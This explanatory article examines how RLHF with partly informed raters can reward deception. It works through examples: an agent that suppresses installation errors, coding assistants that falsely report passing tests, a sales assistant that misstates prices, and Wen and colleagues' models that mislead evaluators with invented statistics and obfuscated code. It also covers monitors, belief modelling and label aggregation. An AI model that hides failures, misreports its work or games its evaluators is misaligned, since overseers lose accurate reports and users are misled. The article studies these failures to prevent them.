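The software-installation example shows how much suspicion a rater needs to prevent deceptive inflation. The agent installs graphics drivers, which earns it 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The agent gains 10 points if the CUDA installation succeeds, which happens with probability p, and loses 5 points if it fails. It can hide a failure by suppressing error messages, but it then loses a further r points, because the rater may object to the hiding itself.

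Suppression removes only errors, so a successful installation appears in the log whether or not the agent suppresses them. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after installing the drivers or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure. She assigns probability p_hide to a hidden failure.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | Log entry about CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
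|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | None | 1 | 1 − p_hide(5 + r) |
| Installs CUDA successfully | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Fails, with normal logging | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Fails, with errors suppressed | None | −4 − r | 1 − p_hide(5 + r) |

The apparent return of a silent log is the average of 1 and −4 − r, weighted by her suspicion. Suppression makes a difference only when the installation fails, and the rater then sees either a silent log or an error worth −4. Training therefore favours suppression over normal logging if 1 − p_hide(5 + r) is greater than −4, which is the same as:

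p_hide < 5/(5 + r)

If r is 1, normal logging scores better only if she is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. If r is 5, that threshold drops to 50%.

For example, if r is 1 and both p and p_hide are 0.5, normal logging has an average true return of 3.5. Its apparent return is the same, because the log always shows what happened. Suppression has a lower true return, 3, but a higher apparent return, 4.5, so training favors it. This happens even though the rater treats a silent log as a bad sign and values it at −2, because she values an error message even lower.

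Her suspicion might even be accurate when she gives her labels. Suppose she is judging an earlier version of the agent, which stopped after installing the drivers four times for every time it hid a failure. She would be right to give each silent log a 20% chance of hiding a failure. Training on her labels would still teach the new policy to suppress errors, and then every silent log it produced after installing the drivers would hide a failure.

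Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. She would then raise p_hide to 1 for the new policy, and suppression would lose its advantage. But they consider this assumption unrealistic. She would have to know how the agent behaves when she can't see it, and she lacks evidence about that. The labels she gave earlier would also still reflect her old beliefs.

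Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always help. If CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. But stopping leaves a silent log, which a suspicious rater may take as a sign of a hidden failure. With p = 0.1, p_hide = 0.9 and r = 1, stopping is worth 1 point but appears to the rater to be worth −4.4, while trying CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5 and appears so. Training therefore leads to overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail because the error message shows the rater that it isn't hiding anything.

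A more trusting rater would instead train the agent to suppress errors. If CUDA has any chance of installing, training won't produce an agent that stops, however suspicious the rater is, because an agent that suppresses errors leaves the same silent log as one that stops when it fails, and sometimes it visibly succeeds.

### When silence looks like success

In Lang and colleagues' other example, a silent log has the opposite meaning. The agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. It gains 5 points if the NumPy installation succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The default log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as not trying. The agent can also produce a verbose log that confirms success, but it loses r points for this because the rater doesn't want to read it.

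Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and r is 1. Apart from the reward for Python, default logging is worth 2 points on average, verbose logging 1.5 and skipping NumPy nothing. Let p_default be the probability the rater assigns to a successful installation when the log is silent. To the rater, skipping then appears to be worth 5 × p_default, and verbose logging its true 1.5. Training produces a policy that skips NumPy if p_default is above 0.3 and uses verbose logging if it is below. The policy never uses default logging, because skipping gives the same silent log without the risk of a visible error.

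Skipping counts as deceptive inflation here. The rater thinks the agent has probably installed NumPy, and training favours the behaviour that gives her this impression. But the agent has only stopped early, without hiding or claiming anything. The definition doesn't require intent, so the theorem isn't evidence that a trained model plans to mislead anyone.

Simulations largely confirmed the thresholds. Lang and colleagues took 28 pairs of runs, calculated how often a simulated rater would prefer each run in a pair, trained a reward model on these probabilities, and found the best policy for the resulting rewards. In the CUDA example, the behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the results matched the theory except in four cases, where the agent chose verbose logging instead of skipping the installation. These results are good evidence that the derivation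 is sound, but not evidence about real raters or language models, since the simulated rater was designed to follow the theory's assumptions.

### What labels leave open when the rater's beliefs are known

Standard RLHF goes wrong in these examples partly because it assumes the rater saw everything. A developer who knew exactly what the rater saw and believed could try to infer the true returns from her labels.

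But the labels may not contain enough information to determine how much the rater values each outcome. Suppose two outcomes look the same to her and she thinks them equally likely. Her labels imply that she values this appearance at 10 points. Each outcome may be worth 10, but one could also be worth 0 and the other 20, or one −80 and the other 100. All three would lead her to make the same choices, however many comparisons she labels. A learner that settled on −80 and 100 would strongly favor one of the outcomes, and it might be the wrong one.

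This happens in the CUDA example, where the rater can't distinguish a successful installation with normal logging from one with errors suppressed. Both runs are worth 11 points, but her labels would fit equally well if a success were worth far more with errors suppressed and far less with normal logging. A policy trained on those incorrect values would suppress errors, even though the developer had modelled the rater's beliefs correctly.

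Random errors in what a rater sees are easier to correct than outcomes that always look the same to her. Suppose outcome a is worth −1 point, outcome b is worth 2, and the rater sees the right one two thirds of the time. If she knows this and thinks the outcomes are equally common, she expects 0 points when she sees a and 1 point when she sees b. The gap between the outcomes has shrunk from 3 points to 1, but a developer who knows the error rate can multiply the smaller gap by 3 to recover the original. This works because what she believes depends on which outcome she sees. If the outcomes always looked the same, she would expect the same value every time, and there would be no gap to scale up.

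Theorem 5.2 gives the general rule. B is now the table of all the rater's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each run. Multiplying B by G gives the value she puts on each observation, and her labels determine these values up to a constant. A change to G doesn't affect her labels if it averages to zero under the beliefs in every row. These changes form the kernel of B, written ker B. In the two-outcome case, the kernel includes adding 10 points to one outcome and subtracting 10 from the other.

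Some of these changes are impossible, because a run's return has to be the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through. Γ is the operation that adds up the rewards, and im Γ is the set of returns it can produce. The returns that fit the labels are therefore:

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c does not affect which policy is best. The ambiguity is the set ker B ∩ im Γ, which contains the possible changes that do not affect the labels. If this set contains only zero, the labels determine everything training needs.

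The NumPy example has no ambiguity because the rater confuses only two runs, stopping after Python and installing NumPy quietly. The runs she can identify share enough steps with stopping after Python to determine its value, and the value of the quiet installation then follows from her average. The CUDA example remains ambiguous because each kind of success appears only in a run that she can't tell from the other. Timing can sometimes help. Lang and colleagues describe two hidden states that look the same but tend to last for different lengths of time. The rater's belief about which state she is seeing then depends on how long it lasts, which is enough to separate their values.

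They also tested a version of RLHF that includes the rater's beliefs in its calculations, with r set to 1:

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Try, with normal logging | Stop | Stop |
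| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip NumPy | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

Modelling the raters' beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. The ambiguity explains the failure in the first CUDA case. The theory predicts ambiguity in the second CUDA case too, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The theory therefore explains two of the three successes, both in the NumPy example.

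Modelling raters' beliefs can produce worse results than standard RLHF. Suppose two actions look the same to raters and are worth equally little, and a third is visibly better. Standard RLHF correctly chooses the third. A learner that models beliefs and accepts any returns compatible with the labels could choose returns that rank one of the two identical-looking actions highest. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for algorithms that act cautiously when several sets of returns fit the labels, but they do not provide one.

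A developer would also never know the rater's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 offers some reassurance. If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns:

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

The bars measure overall size, ρ limits the error in the beliefs, and Q is a factor that depends on the true beliefs and can be large if the rater's evidence is weak. In the noise example, a developer who thought the rater was right 60% of the time, instead of two thirds, would infer a gap of 5 points instead of 3. If the rater were right 55% of the time and the developer assumed 51%, the error about her accuracy would be smaller, but the developer would infer a gap of 15 points instead of 3.

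### How the rater and her evidence are simplified

The rater in this theory calculates expected returns and makes only random mistakes. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption and expect real problems to be at least as bad. That is plausible, but a cruder rater could sometimes do better. One who always rated a silent log below an error message would remove the incentive to hide failures when CUDA is worth trying. The same rule would teach the agent to try CUDA even when it isn't worth trying, so a developer would need to know which situation was more common.

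The theory also assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment. This assumption fits a log better than a report that "all tests pass", because the model writes the report itself. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely says they are growing, but leave such cases out of their analysis. A developer could treat the report as part of the state, but the report's apparent return would then depend on how much the rater trusts such reports, whereas in the examples she only has to interpret the absence of a message.

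*RLHS* (2025) objects that the analysis leaves out how deception affects the user after the interaction. The mathematics could include later effects if the state sequence continued after the conversation, but the installation examples cover only what happens in the terminal. A user who didn't know that the CUDA installation had failed might waste a day on a program that needs it, and only the penalty r accounts for such harm.

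### Modelling what the rater believes about a run

Real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible run. Lang and colleagues suggest that it may be more realistic to model raters' expectations about a few features they care about, such as whether an installation worked. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, where they distinguish the features a run has from the features the rater believes it has.

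Suppose a rater prefers a coding assistant's report because she believes the tests ran. Her label is good evidence that she values running tests, but poor evidence that this report deserves a high score. If a developer could model her beliefs about each run, they could use those beliefs and her labels to infer how much she values each feature, then score each run by the features it actually had. A report that falsely claimed the tests ran would lose the points she gave it for running them.

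With this approach, the developer also can't tell from her labels whether she values the tests or the detail if she believes that the tests ran whenever a report is detailed, and never otherwise. The developer would need some comparisons that include a detailed report for which she believes the tests didn't run, or a less detailed one for which she believes they did.

Since nobody can specify a rater's beliefs exactly, Lang and Forré propose a weaker requirement called covering. Roughly, the developer's model must be able to represent the rater's actual beliefs and values, but it may contain more than she uses. If the model also leaves no ambiguity, fitting it to her labels recovers the right returns. Meeting both requirements is difficult because adding features makes the model more likely to cover the rater's beliefs but also gives it more ways to explain the same labels.

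They suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large pretrained model. The developer could give the model only what the rater saw when learning from her labels, and the full run when scoring the policy. This is still a proposal, and it works only if the model represents a partial log in roughly the way the rater understands it. If the model detected a suppressed error from a clue she had missed, her labels would be interpreted as if she had known about the error.

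Standard RLHF uses the features of the full run in both steps and, as Lang and Forré put it, "hopes for the best". They note that weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, starts from the same mismatch. Its supporters hope the strong model will tend to learn the right values anyway, and look for training methods that make this more likely.

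### Replacing the belief model with a monitor

Li and colleagues object that belief models require someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand. This is feasible when the question is whether there was a failure that the log doesn't show, but not for open-ended conversations. They keep the rater's partial view and add a monitor, a second model that reads the full run and earns points for exposing deception. A verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses points for each claim the verifier confirms.

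They prove that this removes deception if the verifier is perfect, at least one of the best policies is honest, and the expected penalty for any deceptive policy exceeds the advantage it gets from evaluation error. The monitor then reports deception correctly, and the agent does best by avoiding it. The result holds even if the verifier makes limited mistakes, as long as correct claims still score higher than incorrect ones and the penalty remains large enough.

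In the first CUDA example, suppression scored 4.5 in training, normal logging scored 3.5, and half of the installations failed. If the monitor caught every hidden failure, a penalty of more than 2 points for each would make normal logging score higher. The developer could detect the failures without knowing how suspicious the rater is, but would need some idea of how much she overrates silent logs to set the penalty.

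This approach works well for suppressed errors because the full run contains the command that suppressed them. It works less well for lies, because the verifier may find nothing in the run to confirm or refute a claim about what the agent believed.

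## What happens when each rater holds different evidence?

Suppose a sales assistant built on a language model sells the same product to three customers, one after another. It charges them 100, 110 and 120, and tells each that this is the lowest price it has given anyone. Three raters then each read a different conversation. Nothing in any conversation contradicts the claim, so all three answer "honest". The raters who read the second and third conversations are wrong, because those customers paid more than the first.

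These raters agree perfectly, and a hundred more raters per conversation would probably agree with them. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the rater makes mistakes because she never sees the evidence she needs. The sales raters have seen all of the evidence between them, but each has seen only one price. To check the assistant's claims, someone has to compare the three prices and know the order of the sales, because if the assistant had charged 120 first, then 110, then 100, every claim would have been true at the time.

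Pooling the conversations also shows that the false claim recurs, but this doesn't prove that the assistant lied, because it may be unable to look up earlier sales.

### Correct labels that the reward model cannot use

Suppose the developer pools the conversations, corrects the labels, and does the same for thousands of other products. A reward model that still reads one conversation at a time can't distinguish the true claims from the false ones. The price doesn't help, because 110 may be the lowest price for one product and the highest for another. The reward model can learn only that two in three such claims are false.

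Training on the reward model's scores can change how often the assistant tells customers they got the lowest price, but not which customers it tells. Suppose a third of these claims are true, and raters with the pooled record prefer the claim to a plain price quotation when it is true and prefer the quotation when it is false. The claim then wins a third of the comparisons and scores ln 2, or about 0.7 points, below the quotation, so the assistant learns to drop it even for customers who did get the lowest price. If two thirds of the claims were true, the claim would score higher than the quotation by the same margin, and the assistant would learn to make it to everyone.

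*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. It can be a fact the rater saw, the rater's identity or the instructions she was following. For the sales assistant, the developer could remove the hidden context by stating in each input whether an earlier customer paid less.

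### When one rater in five has the log

Evidence can also be concentrated in a few raters. Suppose raters compare a coding assistant's false report that "all tests pass" with an honest "I have not run the tests". One fifth of them have the log and prefer the honest answer 90% of the time. The rest have only the chat and prefer it 30% of the time. The honest answer's share of the comparisons is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

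The difference in reward is ln(0.42/0.58), or about −0.32, so training favours the false report. If q is the share of raters with the log, the honest answer gets the higher reward only if 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) is above 0.5, so q must exceed one third. If the false report were persuasive enough that raters with only the chat chose the honest answer 10% of the time, q would have to exceed one half.

Majority voting, a common way of cleaning up labels, increases the honest answer's disadvantage because it amplifies whatever most raters lean towards. If the developer has five randomly chosen raters judge each comparison and keeps the majority verdict, the honest answer's share falls from 42% to about 35%, and its deficit in reward nearly doubles, to 0.61.

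The developer might instead remove the raters who disagree most with their colleagues. A rater with the log agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about 44% of the time, and a rater without it about 53%. With enough labels per person, the bottom fifth would be the raters who had the log. Removing them would raise agreement between two random raters from 51% to 58%, while the share of labels favoring the honest answer would fall to 30%. In practice the informed raters would stand out less, because the log doesn't matter for many comparisons. The developer can avoid the problem by recording who had the log and using only their labels for claims about what the assistant did. This discards four fifths of the labels for those claims, but most of the discarded labels favor the wrong answer in this example.

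### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A developer with no record of which evidence each rater saw could try to infer which raters are reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They wrote about errors in patients' medical records, but their method became a standard way to combine labels from large pools of paid workers.

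Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse a simple version in which each rater has a fixed probability p of being right about any item. The calculation runs in a loop:

1. Make a first guess at the true labels, for example from the majority verdicts.
2. Estimate each rater's p as the share of her labels that match the guesses.
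3. Guess the labels again, this time giving each rater's vote a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guesses stop changing.

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one rater of the first kind can outvote five of the second. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so her vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer. Dawid and Skene's own version estimates separate error rates for each true label, like a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

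Dawid and Skene's method can identify a small group of experts among many unreliable raters. Gao and Zhou consider a pool in which a few raters are always right and everyone else guesses at random. With 100 experts among 10,000 raters, a majority vote would be wrong about 16% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method does far better given enough items, because the experts agree with one another more often than the guessers do.

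But the raters who lack the log lean towards the false report rather than guessing at random, and this can make the method fail. Reversing every inferred label and replacing every rater's p with 1 − p fits the data exactly as well. Gao and Zhou choose between the two solutions by assuming that raters are right more than half the time on average. In the example, the average is 42%, so the method would select the wrong solution, estimate that the raters with the log are right only 10% of the time, and count their votes as evidence for the false report.

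*On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists another common assumption, that one particular rater is right at least half the time. A developer who knows that only one rater had the log could make this assumption about her to pick the correct solution. The method would then also learn to count the other raters' votes against the answers they chose.

Even this repair relies on what *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption, that raters' responses are independent once the true label is given. One rater's error on an item must not make another rater's error more likely. Raters who read the same chat will often violate this. In the extreme case, those without the log might all choose the more polished answer, which is the false report in 70% of comparisons. Since they always agree, the method would infer that they are always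 right and that the raters with the log are right about a third of the time. The labels it inferred would always favour the more polished answer. Using an informed rater to reverse them would produce labels that always favour the less polished answer, which would be right 70% of the time, compared with 90% for the informed raters alone.

The method can also fail if different raters are good at different things. Gao and Zhou describe an example by Nihar Shah in which half the raters are 80% accurate on a common type of item and guess on a rare type, while the other half do the reverse. The method gives most weight to the raters who do well on the common type, so it keeps making mistakes on the rare one. A plain majority vote does better, because on every item half the raters are 80% accurate and the other half's guesses cancel out. If the rare items are the deceptive ones, a developer who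 weights raters by their overall accuracy could give too little weight to the people who recognise deception.

### Asking raters to predict one another

A rater who has the log also knows that most of her colleagues will disagree with her, but a vote doesn't use this knowledge. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that does. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

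When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, also expected most people to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore very high, and fewer people said yes than predicted, which made "no" surprisingly popular.

The theory assumes that everyone knows how people would vote in each possible world. Perhaps 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were Pennsylvania's capital and 60% if it were not. Since nobody is certain which world is real, people predict a yes vote between those two figures. The actual yes vote of 60% is lower than predicted, which shows that the correct answer is no. Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence ratings alone cannot always identify the correct answer, even with ideal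 reasoners. They construct two questions, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. On both, two thirds of people vote yes with 67% confidence and the rest vote no with 83% confidence.

They tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority. The artwork results show why a majority can do worse than its members. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person.

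In the log example, suppose raters without the log predict that 30% will choose the honest answer, and those with it correctly predict 42%. The average prediction is about 32%, below the actual 42%, so the honest answer is surprisingly popular even though it lost the vote. If the raters without the log had found the prediction too difficult and said 50%, the average would have been 48%, above the actual share, and the false report would have won. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that uninformative predictions push the result back towards the majority. Their rule also needs a question with a correct answer, so the developer should ask "Did the assistant run the tests?" rather than "Which report do you prefer?"

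The same idea can be used to pay raters for honest answers. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, gives each answer this score:

score = ln(actual share of people who gave it / average predicted share)

The average prediction is a geometric mean. With the predictions of 30% and 42%, the honest answer scores about 0.27 and the false report −0.15. If people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, they can expect to score best by answering truthfully. For example, someone who has exaggerated tax deductions will probably think that doing so is more common than other people think it is, and so will expect "yes" answers to be more common than the average prediction.

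Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. In the first experiment, with 133 people, they promised $25 to the top-scoring third of one group and to a randomly chosen third of the other. People paid by score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones, even when they could earn ten cents for every item they said they recognised.

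That is encouraging for a developer whose raters pretend to know more than they do, but the theory assumes that people start from the same beliefs, update them by the laws of probability and belong to a large group. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any actual survey meets these conditions, and they note that truth-telling is not the game's only equilibrium. They also say that honesty remains the best strategy on average in very small groups, but *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a counterexample with three respondents, a common number of raters per item. Even a sincere rater can report only her impression if she hasn't seen the log.

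Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a related method, peer prediction, to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how probable each answer is. A model's answer earns points if reading it helps the expert predict what the others said:

points = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

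Nobody needs to know the correct answer, and the expert can be weak. With an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters, this training restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost in earlier, deliberately harmful training. Honesty is guaranteed to be an equilibrium only if all the models share the same prior beliefs, but Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate guarantee for large, diverse groups whose beliefs differ. The method suits questions on which several models have relevant knowledge. It would be less useful for checking whether one assistant ran its tests in a particular session, because the other models' answers would carry no information about that session.

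### How other answers change the result

With one fifth of raters informed, the honest answer lost a direct comparison with the false report. But it can also end up with a lower score after winning that comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, standard preference learning ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count:

BC(a) = average over all answers b of P(a preferred to b)

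An answer's position therefore depends on how it compares with every alternative. In this invented example, 60% of raters have the log, and a third answer makes the same false claim about worse code. Comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win.

| Answer | Rank among raters with the log (60%) | Rank among raters without it (40%) | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have not run the tests" | 1 | 3 | 0.57 |
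| "All tests pass", with good code | 2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| "All tests pass", with worse code | 3 | 2 | 0.30 |

Raters prefer the honest answer to each false report 60% of the time, but the better false report still ranks first overall because every rater prefers it to the worse one. For the honest answer to rank first, more than two thirds of raters would need the log.

The informed raters could get the result they want by lying. If they all claimed to prefer the worse code, the better false report would lose enough comparisons for the honest answer to win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to reward this kind of misreporting.

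Borda counts also ignore how much an answer matters to each rater. In the main example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to 80% of users and 20 points to the other 20%. Including it is worth 3.2 points on average, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such data, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much.

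Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking of answers. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, as a rater's passing mood might, the ranking generally still follows average value. A log is different because it lowers the value of false reports in particular.

One remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something missing from the input affected the labels. One test used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model's input did not show which instruction the rater had followed. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined, a sign that the combined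 labels followed different instructions.

A developer can also be cautious and score each answer near the bottom of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts, and the most successful cautious version did so for 13.4%. The cautious version's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%. When the same model rated answers by their average score instead, it put the harmful answer first for 32.1% of the prompts, so the improvement came from the caution.

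In the example with three answers, a cautious learner that avoids contested answers would choose the better false report over the honest answer. Raters put the honest answer either first or last, but never put the better false report last. The estimated ranges show that raters disagree, but not which raters had the log.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that distributional preference learning treats every label separately and so loses "persistent annotator identity". A rater who had the log for one comparison probably had it for many others, and a method that links her labels could find a group of raters who consistently distrust certain reports. The developer would still have to decide how to treat that group. A Pareto-optimal solution cannot be improved for one group without making another worse off, which is a reasonable aim if the groups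 want different things. But if one group knows that the tests never ran and the other doesn't, the developer has no reason to protect the second group's preference for the false report.

### Letting raters share what they saw

No method of weighting or scoring votes could correct the labels in the sales example, because no rater had reason to doubt the claim. The raters would have to share their evidence. Many teams already have raters discuss difficult items, or ask an adjudicator, usually a more experienced rater, to decide. When raters have read different material, discussion can add more than it did for DECOR's two specialists. One rater can show another, for example, that the log contains no test command.

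However, raters usually discuss an item because they disagree, and the three sales raters agreed. A developer who sends only disputed items to an adjudicator would never recheck the conversations they rated. To catch such cases, the developer has to select items by the kind of claim they contain, such as statements about other customers, rather than by how raters voted.

What raters tell each other also matters. If they share only verdicts, a rater with the log may give way when she learns that four colleagues disagree with her. But those four have all read the same chat, so they have one piece of evidence between them, not four. This is easier to notice when raters give their reasons too. The developer should also keep the labels from before the discussion, since agreement afterwards is weak evidence that raters would reach the same conclusion independently.

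Pooling can require too many comparisons for people to make, since a thousand conversations contain 499,500 pairs. It takes less work to have a rater or a language model extract each price and each claim about prices, then have a program put them in order and check them, much as Casey and colleagues did with the messages in Four Bridges. But someone has to decide in advance what to extract. A program that compares prices won't detect that the assistant gave two customers contradictory information about a product's safety.

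The developer may not always be allowed to share the evidence. Customers may have negotiated their prices in confidence, and raters may work for different contractors. The developer could keep the prices in a restricted system that tells a rater only whether an earlier customer paid less. That fact is enough to correct all three labels, and the reward model can use it too. Other evidence would be harder to reduce to a yes or no. To judge whether an assistant has gradually steered hundreds of users towards one product, someone would probably have to read many of their conversations.

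## Have models trained on human approval learned to mislead people?

Lang and colleagues' theorem predicts that training on the choices of partly informed raters can favour a model that looks good over one that does well, but their simulations can't show how often this happens with language models. Other researchers have trained language models to win approval and tested whether those models misled anyone. The best-known experiment used real evaluators and found a large effect, but its critics think much of that effect came from mistakes in the set-up.

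### Convincing answers to questions about a story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models of about seven billion parameters on two tasks and had people check their answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Both tasks have answer keys. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers for the reading task, and each programming problem comes with 34 tests on average.

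For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage on the screen. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators didn't have time to use all the evidence. To judge the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

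The training rewards came from three sources. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments in an earlier study, and another was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for the problem. This was meant to mimic the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

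| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column gives the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. After the model was trained on judgements of arguments, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

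Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain why they made more errors. Nor do a few gullible people, since the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the answer keys instead, correctness improved and false positives rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the models learned to make convincing mistakes because the rewards were flawed, rather than because of reinforcement learning in general.

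The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before RLHF, the reading model often argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently for its choice and supported wrong answers with invented statistics or with quotations picked from the passage. The programs became harder to read. In one example, the original model's wrong program was neatly divided into functions and failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong program had tangled loops and passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original.

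These results show deception by effect at most. The experiment did not test whether the models believed their answers were wrong or planned to fool anyone. Wen and colleagues did try a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a similar detector had almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Theirs did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model, perhaps because this model had no hidden plan to detect.

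### Programmers who agreed more than they were right

The programming evaluators' labels correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with the truth (0.49). Wen and colleagues measured these correlations to check their substitute reward, which correlated with the evaluators' labels at 0.59.

Classical test theory gives a rough idea of how much more evaluators would help. If the ten programmers were interchangeable, 0.63 is the reliability of a single label, and the shared part of their judgement correlates with the truth at:

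0.49/√0.63 ≈ 0.62

Averaging the judgements of any number of similar programmers would therefore raise the correlation from 0.49 to at most about 0.62. The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.74 between their shared judgement and the two simplest tests. Their shared judgement was thus more closely related to whether a program passed a couple of easy tests than to whether it worked. The trained model won their approval by passing easy tests.

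The raters could see the whole program, so in principle they could check whether it was correct. But they had only ten minutes and the program was unreadable, so they were in much the same position as a rater who doesn't have the log.

### A reward model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ran this experiment's code in order to build on it and found problems. The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

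The policy was missing most of the story too, because the code cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage's length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o may have misjudged some cases, but it was probably a competent judge, since it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

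In most cases, then, the policy could not work out the correct answer and the reward model could not have recognised it, so training could improve only the argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its responses, as one would expect if it were guessing.

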